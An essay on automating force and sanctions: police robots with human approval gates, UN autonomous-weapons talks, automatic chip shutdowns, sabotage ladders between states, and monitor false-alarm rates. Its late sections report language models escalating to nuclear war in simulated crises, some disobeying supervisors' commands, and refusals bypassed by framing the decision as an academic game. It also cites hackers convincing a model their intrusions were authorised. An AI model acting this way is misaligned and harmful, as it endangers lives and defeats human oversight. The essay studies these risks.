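The best argument for police robots is that they can wait to see whether a threat is real. American courts judge police force by what a reasonable officer would have done in the same situation, and they allow for split-second decisions. If a suspect suddenly pulls a dark object from his pocket, an officer who reasonably believes it is a gun may lawfully shoot him, even if it turns out to be a phone. That justification would not apply to a robot facing the suspect alone, because only property would be at risk.

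Suppose 100 suspects reach into their jackets during an arrest, and two of them draw guns. Officers who fear for their lives might shoot those two and also five who are unarmed. Robots that fired only after detecting a gun could spare the five, at the risk of two robots being destroyed. If each robot costs €50,000, saving up to five lives would cost at most €100,000 in damage. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has similarly argued that in war, a robot with no need to protect itself can wait for stronger evidence before firing.

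A robot can wait to see a gun before using force only if nobody else is in danger, since a hostage could be killed while it waits. Human Rights Watch adds that although machines feel no fear or anger, they also lack people's natural reluctance to kill. Police may also use a robot as a weapon even though it has no life to defend, as they did in Dallas when they used one to deliver a bomb.

The argument mainly supports keeping officers at a distance, which does not require a machine to make the decision. As with speed cameras, most of the benefit comes from the equipment. An officer who watches through a robot's camera from another building is just as safe as if the robot decided by itself, and can wait just as long.

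Removing the operator would mainly help if the radio link failed or a few seconds mattered. Uvalde is a poor example of such a case. Police waited more than an hour to confront the gunman because of decisions about whether to go in, rather than slow reactions, and a remote operator would have needed only moments to approve the use of a drone.

### More force at lower risk

Opponents reply that the police may use force more often if doing so becomes safer for them. Suppose a city has 100 standoffs a year. Without drones, officers storm the building in ten of them and three suspects die. With stun drones, a suspect's risk of death falls from 30% to 5%, but the police use force in 60 standoffs. Three suspects still die, and the police have used force against 50 more people. If they had used the drones only in the original ten cases, they would have saved two or three lives.

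In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (2018), Ba and Grogger studied what happened after Chicago gave hand-held Tasers to many more officers. At first, Taser use rose sharply and the use of other kinds of force fell little. After retraining, officers more often used Tasers in place of both stronger and weaker kinds of force. Fewer officers were hurt, but the number of injured civilians did not fall, and Ba and Grogger found no evidence that the police fired their guns less.

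A drone removes more of the risk to officers than a Taser does, so its effect could be larger. It could also be smaller if a department has few drones and requires a senior officer's permission for each use. Heyns warned that officers may rely on the label "less lethal" and stop asking whether they need as much force as they are using. A city trying such drones could watch for this by counting all uses of force before and after introducing them, including those that injure nobody.

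### Holding fire unless someone approves

Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes controls for military AI systems that the police could adapt. He points out that if a system acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can intervene, nobody has really authorised what it did. The system should therefore pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action, and abort the action unless it has authorisation.

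This would replace the veto arrangement with the approval arrangement. If the operator were distracted or the connection dropped, the weapon would not fire, which is the safe outcome for the person facing it. An AI chip also stops by default when its licence expires, but in that case stopping is the sanction on the chip's owner.

Inaction can still lead to deaths if somebody is shooting. A gunman who fires every two seconds will fire five more shots during a ten-second pause. If the police cut the pause to two seconds, the operator has about as long to decide as a Dutch officer may spend on a parking photo. As a compromise, an officer could identify the gunman and authorise the robot to stop that one person, in that corridor, within the next minute. The robot would then choose when to act. It could still mistake a fleeing student in similar clothes for the gunman, so it would also have to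 abort whenever it lost sight of the gunman.

Oktenli wants a mechanism separate from the AI model to control permission, because people can deceive the model. He cites an attack disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers convinced a model that their intrusions were an authorised defensive exercise. A police robot's weapon could have a lock that the robot's AI could not open. This would protect against somebody who tricked the robot, but not against a hoax emergency call that fooled the officer who controlled the lock.

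He would also decide how much a system may do on its own by what it might harm. It could collect more sensor data or change position without approval, but a person would have to approve any strike that risked irreversible harm. Police weapons are nearly always meant for use on people, so under this rule a police robot could drive, film and perhaps open doors by itself, but would need a person's approval to fire.

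Oktenli warns that a series of harmless steps can add up to serious harm, and this applies to policing too. A robot might follow a frightened man into a dead end, where he picks up a brick to defend himself. Someone who saw only the brick might approve shooting him, even though the robot had caused the confrontation.

American law has faced a similar problem with human officers. *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned an officer who stopped a driver over unpaid tolls, jumped onto the car as it moved off, and shot him. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts must consider the whole encounter, not just the seconds in which the officer felt threatened. It did not decide how much weight to give the officer's own part in creating the danger. A person who approves a robot's shot would likewise need to know how the encounter began, which is hard to explain in ten seconds.

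Oktenli's article describes a design and reports no trials of it. The police could test the system safely with actors and a disabled weapon. The tests should include false alarms, lost connections and people who do not understand the robot's commands, and the police should count how often the system would have fired when it should not have.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible new instrument, according to a UN transcript, but left open whether it would be binding.

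The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to a binding treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries had proposed starting negotiations. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

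They agreed instead that the experts would spend two more years developing an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

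Even a binding agreement might not cover the police. The convention applies to armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars, for countries that accept the amendment, but expressly excluded riots and isolated acts of violence. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working document, limited a draft definition to the convention's scope, although the limit was still in square brackets, which mark unsettled wording. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said that the coming talks would clarify which weapons are prohibited under international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs war.

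The limit is not permanent, because a new protocol to the convention can set its own scope. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers both war and policing. Amnesty International points out that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rule out nearly all police use, since the police seldom need weapons to target anything else. Unlike a ban on using such weapons in war, a ban on making and selling them would also keep them from the police.

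Rules for war do not always apply to policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows the police to use it against rioters. A government could similarly accept a ban on autonomous weapons in war and still buy an automatic tear gas system for its prisons.

Human rights law already applies to the police, regardless of the outcome of the weapons convention talks in Geneva. In 2020 the Human Rights Committee stated that the police must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force against people at a demonstration. Its interpretation carries weight but does not bind courts as a treaty does, and it does not mention drones that only stun people or release tear gas. National legislatures and city councils could adopt rules on those drones without waiting for the other 127 members of the convention.

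## How automatic sanctions between states could lead to armed conflict

Unlike a driver contesting a fine, a state that thinks a sanction is unjust can use its army as well as appeal. Suppose several powers have agreed to limit AI development. A monitor reports that one of them has broken the limit, and the sanction disables that state's chips. The state denies the breach and retaliates, and its rivals start to discuss sabotage or an air strike. Researchers have proposed rules or machinery for most of these steps, but their proposals would automate only the early ones.

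### From a report to a strike

Automatic sanctions would start with a report of a violation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI systems could inspect data centres on site. The system would read the code and commands and might report only whether the facility was building a destabilising new model. This would leak fewer secrets than a human inspection, because inspectors remember what they see. They call the idea speculative. If the system reported only its verdict, the accused government would also have no evidence to rebut, and other governments could not check whether the verdict was right.

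Designers have automated the second step, disabling the chips, more than the others. Hendrycks and colleagues also support chips that disable themselves, mainly to keep the chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Aarne and Petrie consider what to do if two blocs distrust each other's hardware. Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and a device containing both would lock down whenever their outputs differed. A bug in either processor could then stop the chips even if nobody had broken a rule.

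*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and co-authors, also provides for shutdowns. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it requires hardware to be turned off, with continuous proof that it stays off, where verification cannot give enough assurance. Doubt is therefore enough to trigger a shutdown, so a country could lose the use of its chips because a sensor failed.

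The accused state would still choose its own reaction, since nobody in this debate proposes to automate that. It might ask for a second inspection, expel the inspectors, move its work to hidden chips or cut off something its rivals need. An innocent state would find it hard to prove that it had no hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced more than three-quarters of frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

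Rivals who were still suspicious could turn to sabotage and then to force. Scher and his co-authors call such measures Protective Actions. Signatories would agree not to obstruct reasonable ones, and a review would check for abuse. The draft's notes treat narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. According to the notes, a treaty could leave this threat unstated, but states are more likely to comply if they know what will happen. A review might discourage a government from inventing a pretext, but it could not undo deaths from a strike based on a false report.

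In these proposals, people decide whether to attack, but the automated steps before that still affect their decision. By the time a cabinet meets, the system has publicly reported a breach and penalised the accused state. Ministers who doubt the report would have to argue openly for lifting a sanction already in force, which is harder than not imposing one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals would attack a threatening AI project even without a treaty. A state with vastly superior AI could dominate the others, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

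The attacks would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project. Insiders or hackers could then quietly damage the training data or the model to make it perform badly. If that failed, the state could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. The last step would be a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile attacks are probably unnecessary, but that the possibility of them helps with deterrence, because no data centre above ground can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and insiders could still sabotage it.

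They want states to make the ladder clear to one another, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs a consumer chatbot. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that this kind of standoff may arise by default, but says it would be stable only if each side could monitor the other's projects well enough and sabotage them. Better defences against hackers could therefore make matters worse. If a state made its data centres impossible to hack, a rival that had relied on cyberattacks would have only missiles left.

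AI training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for a cyberattack, since the victim may not notice it and a diplomatic row is less likely. But a developer who mistakes the attack for a bug will not be deterred from trying again. A government that expects sabotage may also make the more dangerous mistake of blaming its rival for an ordinary bug and retaliating.

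The trigger for sabotage is also vague. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. A project's safety therefore depends on the rival that is most easily alarmed. Automatic monitoring could help, because a reliable measurement might reassure a government that would otherwise act on a rumour.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI. They think such a war is especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. But they accept that carefully designed deterrence, along with cooperation, might be better than a race to AGI.

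### Whether fear of war is enforcement enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *TIME* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Katzke and Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that an agreement may not need such strong enforcement. They argue that an arms race would be so dangerous for everyone that, once leaders understood this, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

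Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on what a state would gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement collapses without enforcement. They think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. In their illustrative values, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too, since 10 is better than 2.

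It does not need to be certain. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better when

10q > 1 + q

which is true if q is above one in nine, or about 11%. Verification can therefore be far from perfect, as Katzke and Futerman say. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be at least 50% confident, and if it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

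Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, expect states to break treaties unless someone threatens force. They agree with Katzke and Futerman that an AI race could cause a war, but disagree about whether leaders would see this clearly enough to restrain themselves. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and well informed because the advocates of an AI race whom they criticise assume the same. A leader might still break a treaty if he thought that his scientists could control a superintelligence and that his rivals would not dare to attack.

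### One false alarm among twenty sites

Even if every state kept the agreement, the monitors would sometimes report a breach. Suppose there are 20 monitored sites, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and that their faults are unrelated. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If each of 20 sites has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is about 87%. If an independent human check stops nine in ten false alarms, each site's yearly rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance that at least one gets through across the 20 sites falls to about 2% a year, or 18% over ten years.

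The check also makes an alarm more likely to be genuine. Suppose the accused state breaks the agreement in 2% of years, and that neither the monitors nor the check ever miss a real breach. Over 1,000 years, there would be 20 years with a real breach. Without the check, there would also be about 178 years with only false alarms, so an alarm would be genuine about one time in ten. With the check, it would be genuine about half the time.

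With Katzke and Futerman's values, a state should keep its side of the agreement after either kind of alarm, because the chance that its rival is innocent is still far above 11%. A government can respond to the alarm by investigating further, whereas a system that automatically disables the rival's chips responds as if the alarm were certainly true.

These figures hold only if the human check is independent of the monitor. A reviewer who relies on the monitor's own faulty power meter will repeat its mistake. Suppose half the false alarms come from such shared data, and the reviewer still catches nine in ten of the others. Each site's false-alarm rate then falls only to 0.55%, and the yearly chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% instead of 2%.

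A better check would use different instruments and people, such as an inspector with her own meter or a satellite that measures the heat leaving the building. The sites may also share faults. If one bad software update caused all 20 to report a breach on the same day, a government might treat the reports as overwhelming evidence, even though they all came from the same error.

### Credible threats and time to find a mistake

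Automation can make a threat more credible, as Schelling's argument implies. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control. But automation that removes the time in which a government might back down also removes the time in which it might discover a mistake.

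The best-known example of such a pause is from 26 September 1983. A new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar later detected no missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds triggered the alarm.

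How close this came to war is disputed. Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing one, but he had no authority to launch missiles, and Russia has since said that a decision to launch would have needed confirmation from several systems. However, Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack that year, and a warning reported with confidence would have given them only minutes to decide. Either way, the safeguards worked because they did not depend on the satellites. The radar was a separate instrument, and Petrov reasoned about how an enemy would behave, which an officer trained to accept whatever the screen showed would not have done.

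The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation, which entered service in the mid-1980s. In the best-known account, leaders would activate it during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the general staff failed, the power to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

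Some accounts describe Perimeter as fully automatic, while others say that Soviet planners considered such a version and rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still in use, but outsiders do not know exactly how it works. There is also disagreement about whether it made war less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, argued that it let leaders wait after an uncertain warning, because they knew the country could retaliate even if they were killed. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could hardly have deterred an American president who did not know about it.

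If Yarynich was right, a guaranteed response can create a pause rather than remove one, provided the response comes later. Under an AI agreement, for example, a reported breach could lead to a shutdown after three days unless the parties agreed that the report was wrong. The accused state could not count on its rivals hesitating, and inspectors would have time to visit. The United Nations' snapback of sanctions on Iran had a similar 30-day wait.

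The delay would do little harm if the forbidden activity were slow. A state that needed 100 days to train an illegal model would complete only another 3% of the work in three days. The delay would be far more dangerous if the model were already trained and could do serious damage within hours. For that case, the parties could agree on an immediate provisional block. Because a mistaken block might still provoke retaliation on the first day, any such block should cover as few chips as possible.

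### Language models in crisis games

Governments may also ask AI systems how to respond to an alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises an early study of this by Rivera and colleagues from 2024. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national leaders in simulated crises. They chose among actions such as trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, while another model described the consequences. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

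Better reasoning has not solved the problem. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes.

In Payne's more detailed simulations, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

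At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two an accident turned an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even a minimal concession. An accused state may need to make such a concession, for example by admitting an inspector to a site that it considers secret. GPT-5.2 was more aggressive when games had a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17% of its open-ended games. A chip licence that expires on a fixed date also sets a deadline, so a model that seems cautious in ordinary tests might give more aggressive advice as the date approaches.

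The simulations are much weaker evidence of what a real government would do. There were only 21 games, and Payne notes that the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because they came with different scenarios. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and in some scenarios the models were told that their opportunity might not come again. No lives were at stake, and Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and says that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Human players might also escalate in such a game, although Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

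*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models took part. A refusal in a simple safety test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a planning tool. The study varies only the language of the prompt, which matters because rival governments would probably consult such models in different languages. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

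### Incidents caused by machines

A government that disabled a rival's chips by mistake would probably blame a software error, but this may placate the rival less than blaming an official would. An article in Just Security describes research suggesting that security experts are less inclined to escalate after a human error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft, than after an error by an AI-directed system. They may want to punish the rival for letting a machine make a lethal decision. The reaction to disabled chips might be milder than to a destroyed aircraft, and what experts say about an imaginary crisis may not predict what they would do in a real one. But if the finding holds, states that automate sanctions need to make fewer mistakes than states that leave them to officials, because rivals are more likely to escalate after a machine's mistake.

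Accidents can also come from automatic cyber defence, which has to act quickly because an attack can spread through a power grid before an operator reads the alert. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes an invented case in which software detects malicious commands at a substation. Within milliseconds it isolates part of the network, reroutes traffic and blocks outside connections. This protects the grid but may disrupt connected systems in a neighbouring country before anyone there receives a warning.

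Most systems today follow rules that people have approved in advance, and Yazdinejad and colleagues say that software that chooses freely among responses is still largely conceptual. But even simple rules can affect a neighbouring country. International norms on cyberattacks focus on what states intend, but a private company often runs the defence, and nobody may have intended the particular action. The neighbouring government then has to decide whether the effect was an accident or an attack.

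Automatic defences and automatic sanctions could trigger each other. Suppose one country's software misclassifies messages from a foreign licence server as an attack and blocks them. The country's AI chips can't renew their licences, so they shut down. The monitors lose contact with the chips and report that the country is evading inspection. Its government sees thousands of chips fail at once and suspects sabotage. Both governments now have evidence of a hostile act, although every machine followed its instructions and no person chose to act.

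Yazdinejad and colleagues propose limits on what defensive software may do alone, thresholds at which a human must take over, records that investigators can examine afterwards, and coordination across borders. In this example, the licence server's operator could warn the other country before changing how the server sends its messages. If a renewal were missed, engineers could call each other while the chips kept running under their old licence. A state could exploit this extension by deliberately blocking the server, so the extension would have to be short, and inspectors would need to be able to reach the site before it ended.
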